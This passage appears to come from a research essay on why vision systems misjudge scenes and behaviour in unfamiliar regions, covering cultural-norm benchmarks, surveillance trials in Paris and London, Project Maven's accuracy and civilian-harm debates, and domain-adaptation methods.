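The accuracy gap between North America and Africa was 14.4 points for the Kinetics network and 3.8 for the AViD one. Accuracy was about 13 points higher with the AViD network in Asia and Africa, but only 2.4 points higher in North America. Some of the improvement could come from learning the style of the AViD collection, since the test clips belong to it, but that should have helped in every region. The true gap for the Kinetics network may be larger than the table shows, because Piergiovanni and Ryoo used a network trained on Kinetics to suggest labels for the clips, and about 200,000 of the 500,000 they first labelled were ones it had classified with high confidence.

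This experiment compares regions but does not isolate the effect of customs, because the clips also differ in clothing, buildings and objects. Networks can recognise many actions from those alone. Given a single frame, a network recognised 32.5% of all AViD actions, about two-thirds of its score with 64 frames. A lower score in another region may therefore have little to do with how people move.

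Even where customs differ, AViD mostly tests a different problem from the one in the two villages, where the same movement has different meanings. Piergiovanni and Ryoo show people in four countries greeting each other in visibly different ways. A network that was not trained on one of these greetings may fail to recognise it, but more examples would fix that without changing the meaning of anything the network has already learned.

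People's appearance can also affect how a model labels their actions. In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) compared videos that differed only in the actor's skin tone. A model labelled the movement "cartwheeling" when the actor had lighter skin and "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the actor had darker skin. This is strong evidence that the model used a shortcut in that example, but it isn't evidence about customs and can't show how common the error is. A system with such a shortcut could still do worse in a region because of what the people there look like.

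### Judging gestures and manners

Researchers can use gestures to test whether a model accounts for local meaning, by keeping the picture the same and changing only the country. For *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola and colleagues collected judgements of 288 gesture-country pairs, spanning 25 gestures and 85 countries. About five people from the country's region rated each pair. A gesture counted as offensive in a country if at least three of them considered it offensive or rude, or if one considered it hateful. The researchers then showed pictures of the gestures to eight vision-language models, named a country and asked how offensive each gesture would be there.

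Some models did little better than chance, and others flagged far too many gestures. GPT-4o caught 87% of the offensive gestures but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. When the researchers added a description of the scene, false positive rates for the three models that flagged the most rose from 58–70% to 67–85%. The descriptions for harmless gestures were based on settings that local annotators considered appropriate, so they should have made the task easier. These models are now old, but the result shows that a system may fail to benefit from useful context.

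The answers also depended on the question. When asked whether a gesture was suitable for its American purpose, such as wishing someone luck, GPT-4o approved it in 82.8% of cases where it was offensive locally. Yet the same model labelled too many gestures offensive when asked directly about offence. A security system that checks only whether conduct looks threatening could similarly flag too much harmless conduct.

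*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of customs in 16 countries, using 3,272 pairs of pictures that differ in one culturally relevant detail. In an example from Japan, a guest presents a plate decorated with four fish in one picture and three in the other. Four is unlucky there because the word for it sounds like the word for death. A model has to classify each picture as culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral, and it gets credit for a pair only if both answers are right. Random guessing would succeed on about 11% of pairs.

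The researchers also gave the models a correct written description, first with the picture and then without it, to test perception and judgement separately.

| Pairs judged correctly (%) | Picture only | Picture and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3 | 32.7 | 40.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7 | 37.8 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23.0 | 30.8 | 32.7 |

The descriptions helped a great deal, so part of the problem was that the models misread the pictures. But the best result was 45.3%, so even with an accurate description of the scene, the model misjudged more than half the pairs. This is the clearest measurement of a system having the right facts and still reaching the wrong conclusion. It does not fully separate misreading from misjudgement, because the descriptions are the prompts the researchers used to generate or find the pictures, and a prompt may emphasise the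 important detail more than the picture does.

There are other reasons to treat the scores with caution. Three local people judged each pair, and a majority was enough to settle a label, so some locals would disagree with the answers. Only 7% of the pairs use real photographs. The rest use computer-generated images, and the three models whose results were broken down by image source did worse on the real ones. The models did worst on customs from sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and South-East Asia, and better on those from Western Europe and South America.

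*NormViz* also offers some evidence that more data can help. Yerukola and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B, on 64,000 generated pictures with explanations of other customs, and its score rose from 14.9% to 27.7%. The gains were largest in the regions where models had done worst. Part of the improvement may come from learning when to use each of the three answers, since the model became much better at recognising neutral pictures but hardly better at recognising meaningful ones. Although the training helped in most countries, the model's score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points.

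Video adds timing, tone of voice and other people's reactions. *VideoNorms* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese television series. The models had to decide whether a character was following or breaking a stated social norm. When the character followed the norm, the odds of a correct answer were 57% higher for the American clips than for the Chinese ones. For example, a model that was right about 70% of these Chinese clips would be right about 79% of the American ones. The study found no clear difference when the character broke the norm, but only about 46 of the 269 Chinese examples showed a broken norm.

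The models received the norm in words, so ignorance of the rule cannot fully explain this gap. Language may be part of the reason. One model did better on the Chinese clips with video alone than with a transcript added, and Varimalla and colleagues suggest that poor Chinese transcription could be responsible. The models were also worse at citing gestures, gaze and other non-verbal evidence than at citing speech, which is a concern for surveillance because the footage often has no sound. The clips differ from surveillance footage, however, because comedy actors exaggerate their reactions and a street camera rarely gets such a good view.

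### Emotions, walking and violence

Some systems try to infer emotions from faces or bodies. A survey, *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025), describes gentle nodding as a usual sign of patience and quick nodding as a possible sign of impatience. It also warns that many traditional gestures differ in meaning between cultures, and that researchers still need to study how culture and context affect body language. A system that scores quick nodding as agitation could therefore measure the movement accurately but misjudge the person. AViD cannot be used to measure how often systems misread facial expressions, because its makers blurred the faces and removed actions such as smiling.

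How people walk and stand also varies by region. People in Latin America and the Middle East tend to stand closer together than people in North America or northern Europe, according to research cited in *Mind the Gesture*. A detector that treats closeness as a sign of confrontation could therefore raise more false alarms in Cairo than in Stockholm. This is a plausible prediction from research on people, not a measurement of any software's error rate. A test comparing the two cities would have to allow for pavement width, traffic and camera height, which also affect how people move and how the software measures their movement.

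Training a violence detector on one dataset and testing it on another runs into the same difficulty. UCF-Crime consists of surveillance footage, while XD-Violence includes many clips from films. If a detector trained on one does badly on the other, the cause may be camera movement, editing or picture quality, so a low score would not show that cultural differences caused the errors. A high score would not show that the detector can interpret behaviour from another culture either, because an explosion or a street fight looks violent almost anywhere.

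### The Paris Olympics trial

A French law of May 2023 allowed the police and transport operators to run behaviour-detection software on surveillance cameras at large events, including the 2024 Olympics. The software was designed to detect specific situations, such as people entering a restricted area or leaving a bag unattended, and alert an operator, who decided what to do. The official evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), describes very uneven results. The figures below come from RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and cover the Olympics.

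| Type of alert | Correct | False | Useful to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a restricted area | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 2 |
| Crowd density | 305 | 41 | 1 |

The software correctly identified what it detected in 1,569 cases, but staff found only 14 of the alerts useful, fewer than 1 in 100. The Comité d'évaluation explains the difference by distinguishing technical errors from operational ones. Mistaking a shadow for a person is a technical error. An alert about a maintenance worker who is allowed on the tracks is an operational error, because the software did what its users set it to do but they don't need the alert.

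These alerts are good field evidence that correct detection is not enough. The missing fact was usually something like a worker's permission to be there, so the alerts do not show a cultural difference. A list of working hours and authorised areas might prevent many such alerts, which fits the argument for adding context.

Many other errors were failures of perception. In stations run by SNCF, the national railway, 168 of the 270 alerts for abandoned objects during the Games were false. Station furniture caused 94 of these, and reflections, puddles and lighting caused 35. The software sometimes mistook seated or motionless people, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects. Heavy rain at the start of the Games also disrupted some detections, because technicians had set up the system in good weather.

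The city of Cannes tested another company's software for detecting firearms at the film festival. It raised false alarms when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and it missed some police weapons held close to the body. Results improved at a later Christmas market, partly because the city used lower cameras. The Paris police tried to detect people who had fallen, but the software confused them with objects of a similar size, so the police did not use this function during the Games. In Cannes, it was also difficult to distinguish people who had fallen from those who had sat or lain down deliberately.

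Some good results were partly due to cautious settings. RATP set the speed threshold for sudden crowd movements so high that it received no alerts for them during the Olympics. Operators rarely checked for missed events, because people would have had to watch the same footage, so nobody knows how many there were. The French Sénat concluded that the results were too limited and fragmentary to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it. *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* (Dumortier, 2026) reports that, according to the parliamentarians and the evaluation committee, the software did not contribute significantly to the security of the Games.

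The committee's figures compare operators, places and types of alert. They show the effects of cameras, weather and settings within France, but cannot be used to estimate how the software would misjudge behaviour in another country.

### The Willesden Green trial

Transport for London tested 11 algorithms at Willesden Green, a Tube station in north-west London, from October 2022 to September 2023. The software analysed live video for aggression, weapons, fare dodging and people falling onto the tracks. It issued more than 44,000 alerts, and station staff received 19,000 of them in real time, according to documents WIRED obtained.

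Transport for London's camera software could not reliably recognise aggression, so it issued an alert when someone raised their arms. Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers* reports that the documents called this a "common behaviour linked to acts of aggression". But people also raise their arms in frustration, to get someone's attention or, as in SIPRI's hypothetical case, to surrender. A system can detect the posture perfectly and still be unable to distinguish these meanings.

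Detecting fare dodging caused a similar problem. PoliticsHome's *Test tube* describes how the system flagged children who walked through ticket gates close behind a parent, because they looked much like fare dodgers following a stranger. Its operators could adjust the system because London staff knew what the children were doing. In an unfamiliar place, operators might not recognise the mistake, particularly if they never learned what happened after an alert.

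A police officer brought firearms to the station to help train the weapon detector. No real incident occurred during the trial, so even a year of live video from a busy station could not show whether the system would recognise an actual attacker.

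## What is known from military use

Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI programme, started in April 2017 as an effort to recognise objects in drone video. Its software now helps US forces find targets around the world. Several reports describe poor accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, but few explain how it was measured. The programme's budget is classified, and the programme has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years, as Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven. Much of the public record therefore comes from officials' remarks and Manson's interviews.

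### The first deployments

Allen (2017), an early admirer of Project Maven, reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that people had labelled more than 150,000 images for its first training sets. The team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018, so that the data would cover a wide range of altitudes, viewing angles and image resolutions.

In December 2017, analysts at an undisclosed location in the Middle East tried the software on live video from a small ScanEagle drone. After a few days, it identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists*. The team updated the algorithm six times in about eight days, and its accuracy rose to about 80%.

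Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Maven, said the software was working in a different environment from the one in its training video. There might be more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that had not appeared in some of the videos. He said the software still worked, but these differences made it important to refine it in the first five days. He was describing covariate shift, in which the scenes change but the correct label for an object, such as a car, does not. According to Government Executive, the training video also came from the Middle East, so the mismatch was between landscapes in the same region.

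The rise from 60% to 80% fits Shanahan's explanation, but it does not show how much accuracy the software lost by moving, because the article does not give the software's accuracy in the training region. Some of the updates may have fixed faults that would have caused errors anywhere. The team was also adjusting the software to one location, so the 80% is a poor guide to its accuracy at the next one.

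According to Manson, Maven also went to Somalia that month, where its reception was worse. The software examined each frame of video separately, so the box around an object flickered when the software detected the object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked far too many things. Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the analysts soon stopped using it. Kraus adds that the special operators disconnected the software because they found it useless. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that the early algorithms in Somalia labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the following year, they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

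The Maven team then sent someone who understood drone video to work alongside the analysts in Somalia and improve the display. During a live raid, the software detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. But more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus.

That error rate could be consistent with 80% accuracy, because the two figures may measure different things. Suppose a video shows 100 objects. The software correctly marks 80 of them but also draws 100 boxes around bushes and shadows. It has identified 80% of the objects, but 100 of its 180 boxes (56%) are wrong. The figures may also describe different places or versions of the software.

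Some of the problems in Somalia had little to do with the landscape. The developers struggled to connect the software to older military systems, and the flickering came from the way the software processed video. Clouds also caused problems, but they occur in other regions too.

### Where the first training footage came from

Somalia was an unfamiliar region for Maven only if the training footage came from elsewhere, and sources disagree about where it came from. Government Executive describes thousands of hours of archived battlefield video from the Middle East. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the British monitoring group Airwars, that the models first learned from thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia itself. Manson mentions thousands of hours of footage from across Asia and the Middle East in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, a published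 extract from her book, but she is describing the video Maven was supposed to sort through, which may not be the video its developers trained it on.

If the training footage came from the Middle East, unfamiliar terrain could explain many of the errors in Somalia. If it came from Somalia, the software did badly in the region it was trained on, and the more likely causes are immature software or too few labelled examples. Different versions may also have been trained on different footage, in which case both accounts would be true.

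The developers had labels for only a tiny part of the thousands of hours of footage. At 30 frames a second, the 150,000 labelled images amount to about 83 minutes of video. These images may not have come from the same mixture of places as the rest, so knowing where the archive footage was filmed would not show which places the labelled images covered.

### Accuracy in snow and desert

The most widely repeated comparison between Maven and human analysts comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and only 30% in snow. York (2024) repeats these figures in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, an article for the Kyiv Independent, but gives no figure for soldiers in snow, so part of Maven's drop may be because snow-covered tanks are hard for anyone to recognise. Maven's 2017 figure was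 for people, cars and buildings, so the 60% for tanks is not evidence that it had failed to improve since then.

Two later accounts give similarly low figures for difficult terrain. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that the first generation of models scored below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. It takes these figures from an article in The Intercept, which drew them from Manson's book, and notes that The Intercept does not apply them to Somalia. It is unclear whether the two accounts draw on separate tests.

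These figures suggest that Maven did much worse in some conditions than in others, but they do not isolate the effect of moving to a new country. Snow falls every winter in places where a system may have worked well in summer. Airwars also lists decoys, which are deliberate deception, among Maven's weaknesses. The figures do not show how confident the software was in its wrong answers. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that one US Air Force missile recogniser was 90% confident but right 25% of the time.

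More recent figures mostly concern speed. Object recognition is now one part of the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other data on a single map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, reports that US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. GZERO Media (2026) reports that large language models, added later, raised the number of targets the system could process in a day from about 1,000 to 5,000. Neither source gives an updated accuracy figure for object recognition.

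A platform with many kinds of data could catch some regional errors. If the video software labels a rock as a truck, radar or an earlier satellite image may show that nothing has moved there for months. CSIS argues in its guide that the system speeds up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement. It cites an exercise in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. But this measures productivity, and the guide does not give the share of targets that the smaller team got right.

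Speed can also weaken the human check, as Bruun and Bo warned. GZERO Media reports that Manson described an army targeter who repeatedly clicked "accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Ukraine and the Pacific

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave the US its first chance to try Maven in a conventional war. York reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, whose troops used it to help Ukraine, called the war "our laboratory". After early technical problems, Donahue's corps passed on as many as 267 possible targets in a day, according to Kraus. The system has since spread to US commands responsible for Africa, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific.

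Data from Ukraine could help a perception system elsewhere, depending on what the system had to recognise. The same model of tank has much the same shape in another country, so pictures of damaged, camouflaged or half-hidden tanks in Ukraine would be useful there too. The fields and tree lines around them would be less useful, and a system could even learn to rely on them as a shortcut, as happened with the grass in the radar tests.

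Label shift would also be a problem, because a large tracked vehicle is often military near a front line but more likely to be an excavator in a peaceful district. To measure how well data from Ukraine transfers to another region, an army would need to compare a model trained on that data with one trained locally, as Al Emadi did for satellite images. A count of successful strikes in Ukraine would not show this.

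When Maven's staff turned to the Pacific, they collected a huge new set of images and trained algorithms on it to recognise Chinese warships, Manson told Hendrix. Video demonstrations for senior officers showed the software identifying Chinese destroyers. At sea, even with the new training data, spray on the lens could interrupt a small drone boat's tracking of a ship because the camera was close to the water. The team also had trouble installing the algorithms on commercial drones, whose makers had their own recognition software and did not think they needed Maven's.

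### Civilian harm in Somalia

In November 2026, Airwars released Shabibi's analysis of civilian harm before and after Maven reached Somalia. The Intercept also published it, under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The analysis compares the two years up to December 2017 with the two years after. The first three rows below give its figures as reported by Bot Mutiny, and the last row is derived from them.

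| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came with the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

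The higher rate is weak evidence that strikes had become less accurate. The shares in the table imply about 9 harmful strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second. With so few cases, a rise from 1 in 7 to slightly more than 1 in 5 could easily be due to chance.

Counts of civilian casualties are uncertain because outsiders and the US military disagree about who died. In 2020, The Intercept reported that US Africa Command accepted only two civilian casualties from hundreds of strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade. But the command's internal documents listed seven reports of civilian harm from the first half of 2019, which alleged that at least 18 people had been killed or wounded.

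Airwars grades local reports by how well supported they are. Its *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary of records since 2007, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from reports that Airwars graded as fair or that US forces confirmed. The minimum deaths in the table total 104 in only four years, more than the lower estimate of 91 for the whole campaign. The 2026 analysis may therefore include less well-supported reports, or Airwars may have revised its records since the summary.

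### Other explanations for the rise

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept's article lists all these changes as possible contributors.

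In 2016, the Obama administration allowed airstrikes to protect African troops as well as American ones, according to The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the US military. This further complicates the comparison because the period before Maven spans more than one set of rules, so its average does not describe the situation just before Maven arrived.

The number of strikes also seems to depend heavily on who is president. One count in Common Dreams lists 63 US airstrikes in Somalia in 2019, but only 51 in the four years of Joe Biden's presidency, when Maven was spreading through the US military. This count differs from Airwars' because it does not include every alleged strike. Poor intelligence on the ground is another possible cause of harm. *Death From Above*, in The Nation, reports that a senior Somali security official said there was not enough intelligence to justify the strikes.

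December 2017 is also a doubtful starting date for Maven's influence. According to Manson, the operators in Somalia disconnected the software soon after it arrived and only later began using it again. The analysis counts those early months as part of the Maven period, although the software can hardly have contributed to strikes while it was disconnected.

To attribute a death to regional shift, an investigator would need to show that Maven contributed to the strike, that it made a mistake, that the people in charge relied on the mistake, and that the software made the mistake because the scene differed from its training data. Casualty counts contain none of this information. The link to training data would be especially hard to establish if the first training footage did come from Somalia.

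Even the US military may not know which of its strikes involved AI. In February 2024, a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said that month that computer vision had helped identify targets for that night's wave of more than 85 strikes. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the official had described.

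A correct detection can also contribute to civilian deaths. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review, according to Shabibi. If Barakat's account is right, people misjudged who was in a vehicle that the software had correctly detected.

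Maven could have raised the death toll in Somalia in a similar way, without any loss of accuracy. It was meant to find more targets faster, and more targets can lead to more strikes. The Intercept's article notes that the increase in strikes is consistent with this purpose but does not blame Maven for the deaths. It concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this conclusion better than a claim that AI caused the increase, though they also cannot rule out that harm would have been even higher without Maven.

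### The case made by Maven's defenders

Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, responded to the Somalia analysis by calling Maven's technology critical to protecting civilians in war. Bot Mutiny reports that a spokesperson added that the US military was now better prepared to win wars responsibly and precisely. The response offers assurance about the present system but does not address how its first version performed in Somalia.

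In 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven was not involved, and one member of the Maven team argued that the civilians would have lived if the military had already been using AI on its drone video. *Point, click, destroy* describes an incident that supports the general idea. Just before a planned drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the military ran Maven on the same video, Maven detected him sooner.

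Finding the shepherd is a good example of what a fast detector can do, but one successful detection does not show how reliable the detector is. A system that marked every bush would also have found him. The detector's value to an analyst also depends on how many false alarms it raises in the same landscape. The first analysts in Somalia gave up on Maven partly because it marked so much.

Another team member told Manson that an algorithm would have prevented a friendly-fire incident in 2011, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". But according to Bloomberg's figures, human analysts identified tanks more accurately than Maven did, so the machine can be worse. Software can still reduce some kinds of mistake. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a study of thousands of incidents in countries including Somalia, describes a pilot who attached information about a threat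 to the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces. A program that kept track of locations might have prevented that error even if it was bad at recognising objects in new terrain.

A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people who say the project will save lives do not specify how. Kraus thinks this complaint is easy to dispute, because AI can quickly spot civilians whom people might miss. But Kraus considers AI's overall effect on civilian deaths unclear. One reason is that more efficient targeting could encourage commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk.

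Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven from 2017 to 2021, defended its early failures differently. According to Manson, he argued that the military could improve AI only by using it in real wars before it was reliable, which would also teach a new generation of fighters when to trust it. The rapid gains in December 2017 lend this some support, since the developers had not seen that landscape before and could adjust the software once they had. But they could have learned much of this by flying a drone over the area and labelling the video before anyone used the software in an operation. Early use in combat also puts local people at risk from the software's mistakes. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers".

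## How far local data and adaptation close the gap

Maven's accuracy rose within days once its developers could adjust the software to the local landscape, which suggests that missing coverage was part of the problem. Researchers can test this more carefully by giving a system a known amount of local data and comparing it with a system trained locally from the start. If a little local data restores most of the lost performance, gaps in coverage probably caused much of the loss. If it does not, the cause may be the sensor, the labelling or a difference in what things mean. Kalluri and colleagues use a simple measure of success:

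share of gap closed = (score after adaptation − score before) / (score with local training − score before)

### Cars in Germany and the United States

Self-driving cars often carry lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, studied detectors that draw a three-dimensional box around each car in such a cloud. They trained one on KITTI, a dataset recorded around the German city of Karlsruhe in clear daytime weather. They tested it on three American datasets (Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo) and on nuScenes, which comes from Boston and Singapore. They counted a box as correct if its overlap by volume with the true box was above 0.7.

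The detector trained on German data had an average precision of 11.9 out of 100 on nearby, unobstructed cars in the Waymo data, compared with 85.3 for a detector trained on Waymo.

Most of this loss came from boxes of the wrong size. When Wang and colleagues gave each detected car its true dimensions without changing the box's position or rotation, the score rose from 11.9 to 77.1. The average car in the German KITTI dataset is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 wide and 1.53 high, compared with 4.80, 2.11 and 1.79 in Waymo. A box the size of the average KITTI car, placed perfectly inside the average Waymo car, would fill only 53% of its volume and count as a miss. Lidar measures only the sides of a car that face it, so the detector has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training data.

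Wang and colleagues tested a correction that needs only the average length, width and height of cars in the new country. They calculated how much these differed from the German averages, enlarged every box in the German training scenes by that amount, and stretched the points inside to fit. They then trained the detector a little longer on the altered scenes. They also tried the correction with average sizes from national car sales, and separately trained the detector on ten labelled local scenes.

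| Average precision, nearby cars | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-trained, no correction | 27.7 | 13.3 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
| Corrected with the dataset's average car size | 48.2 | 23.9 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| Corrected with sales figures | 32.8 | 24.4 | 69.9 | 22.8 |
| Ten labelled local scenes | 49.2 | 21.7 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| Trained locally | 57.8 | 38.1 | 87.3 | 85.3 |

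Correcting for average car size closed between 43% and 68% of the gap. This is strong evidence that the difference in car size was a cause, because the detector was still trained only on German streets recorded with the German sensor. The same correction helped less between American datasets, where car sizes are similar, and sometimes lowered the score.

Wang and colleagues describe the results with sales figures as slightly worse than those with dataset averages, but on Waymo the sales figures closed only 15% of the gap. Based on sales figures, American cars were about 15 centimetres wider than German ones, while the cars in Waymo were 49 centimetres wider. One possible reason is that Waymo's annotators labelled all kinds of vehicles as cars, so its "average car" includes trucks. If so, the dataset averages corrected for local labelling habits as well as local cars.

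Car size explains only part of the gap. A detector trained on Argoverse scored 40.2 on Waymo, less than half the score of one trained on Waymo, although both datasets are American. The datasets also use different sensors. The nuScenes sensor has half as many laser beams as KITTI's, which makes distant cars hard to detect.

Later work supports the main finding. *SAILOR* (2022) describes the correction as the standard approach to differences in object size. Eskandar (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D*, tested nine detectors and found that adjusting their built-in object sizes was crucial for moving between locations, even without retraining. However, when Wang and colleagues simply added the size difference to the detector's finished boxes, the score fell on three of the four datasets, because the detector had already made its boxes somewhat larger for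 the larger cars.

### Fine-tuning on local labels

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples. Developers collect images in the deployment region, people label them, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on those images. Developers can adjust the whole network or only part of it, as Richards and colleagues did when they retrained just the last layer of an object classifier. They also need to keep some local images out of training for testing, because a model can memorise a small training set.

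The ten labelled scenes in the car study closed 34% of the gap on nuScenes and 71% to 80% on the other datasets. In the opposite direction, detectors trained on Lyft and Waymo data needed only 20 labelled German scenes to match one trained from scratch on 500. The existing detectors had already learned most of what they needed to recognise a car, and the local labels corrected the rest.

Pretraining can further reduce the number of labels needed. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) reports strong results in detecting clouds and floods with 25% of the available labels from Kanyini, a satellite whose images differed from the training data mainly because they came from a different sensor. The result shows how efficiently the model learned from new labels, but not how well it would adapt to a new country.

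Fine-tuning can address every kind of shift if the labels contain the missing information. Ten street scenes include plenty of ordinary cars but probably no armoured vehicles. Local images labelled by foreign annotators would teach a model how a place looks but could also teach it the annotators' misunderstandings of what people there are doing.

### Adapting with unlabelled local images

Labelling images is slow, and *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* (Prabhu, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2022) calls it expensive and difficult to scale. Unsupervised domain adaptation needs labels only for images from the training region, which it combines with unlabelled images from the deployment region. *FlowEO* (2025) divides the methods into those that change the model and those that change the local images to resemble the training data. The second kind lets developers keep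 the model as it is.

A common way to change the model is to make its features similar in both regions. At each step, the training program runs images from both regions through the network, measures how far their features differ, and adjusts the network to reduce

loss on labelled training images + λ × difference between the regions' features

where λ sets the importance of the second term. One method, MMD, compares the average features of the two regions. Another, DANN, trains a second network to work out which region an image came from, while the first network learns features that make this impossible.

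In self-training, the model labels the local images itself, keeps the high-confidence labels, and trains on them as if they were correct.

Prabhu and colleagues tested four methods on two image collections, Dollar Street and GeoYFCC. On Dollar Street, models trained on pictures from North America and Europe had to recognise household objects in Africa, Asia and South America. On GeoYFCC, models trained on pictures from North America were tested on pictures from Asia, Australia and South America. One of the methods, SENTRY, is a form of self-training that also checks whether a prediction stays the same when the picture is slightly altered.

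| Accuracy in the new regions (%) | Dollar Street | GeoYFCC |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.7 | 42.9 |
| MMD | 55.8 | 43.5 |
| DANN | 54.8 | 42.6 |
| SENTRY | 55.7 | 42.6 |
| Selective self-training | 58.7 | 45.2 |
| Trained on local labels | 67.7 | 56.8 |

The best method, selective self-training, closed 31% of the gap on Dollar Street and 17% on GeoYFCC. These figures may overstate its benefit, because it also used a modified network, which could account for some of the improvement. However, the gap is partly due to the amount of training data. The locally trained Dollar Street model had about 7,000 labelled pictures, while the original had about 2,600.

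The errors that remained often involved unfamiliar surroundings. Toothbrushes in the North American and European pictures were mostly in bathrooms, while elsewhere people photographed them in many other places, including on walls and roofs. The mix of objects within a category also changed, with far more brooms under "cleaning equipment" in the new regions. The adapted model tended to fall further behind the local one in categories where this mix had changed most.

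Kalluri and colleagues got even worse results with pictures from the United States and Asia. They tried eight adaptation methods on places and objects, training on each region and testing on the other, and all 32 scores were lower than those without adaptation. For models trained on American pictures and tested on Asian places, even the best method lowered accuracy from 36.3% to 34.7%. The same methods had worked well on DomainNet, where the images differ in visual style, such as photographs and sketches.

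Matching features across regions can do harm partly because of label shift, a difference in how common each category is. Suppose half the training pictures show stadiums and half show monasteries, but 90% of the local pictures show monasteries and only 10% show stadiums. If the features of the two regions match perfectly, a classifier that is always right on the training pictures will call half the local pictures stadiums, so at least 40% of its local answers must be wrong. Developers can correct for a different mix of categories, but they first have to estimate the local mix.

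Unsupervised adaptation is more useful when local labels are too scarce to train a good model. *Multi-level latent-diffusion adaptation for cross-region point cloud segmentation of ancient terraces* (2026) compares two archaeological sites, Teyuna and Miraflores. A model trained on the few labelled terraces at Miraflores had an F1 score of 0.440. A model trained on labels from Teyuna and unlabelled data from Miraflores scored 0.459, or 0.542 when it also received information about the shape of the ground. According to the paper, these results don't show that adaptation is generally better than local labels, because the local model had so few examples.

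### Training for regions with no local data

An army may have no images of the place where it will next use a system. Domain generalisation is meant to prepare a model for such places. Developers gather labelled data from several regions, record which region each image came from, and change the training procedure to discourage the model from relying on clues that work in only some regions. One method, GroupDRO, concentrates training on the region where the loss is highest, and others penalise features that differ between regions. *CoDEx* (Kuriyal, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a separate expert model for each region and selects the most suitable experts for each new satellite image.

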